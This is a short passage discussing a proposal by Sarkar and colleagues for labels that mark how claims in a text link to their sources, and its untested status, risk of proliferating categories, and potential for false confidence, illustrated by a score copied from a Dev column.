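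Nobody seems to have tested whether such labels help people catch wrong links. Sarkar and colleagues present theirs as a proposal. They note that almost any inference can be said to depend on some assumption, so the categories could multiply until annotators and readers can't use them. Labels could also create false confidence. If a text gave our model's test score as 83.5, the label "copied" would be accurate, but a reader would still have to notice that the number comes from the Dev column.
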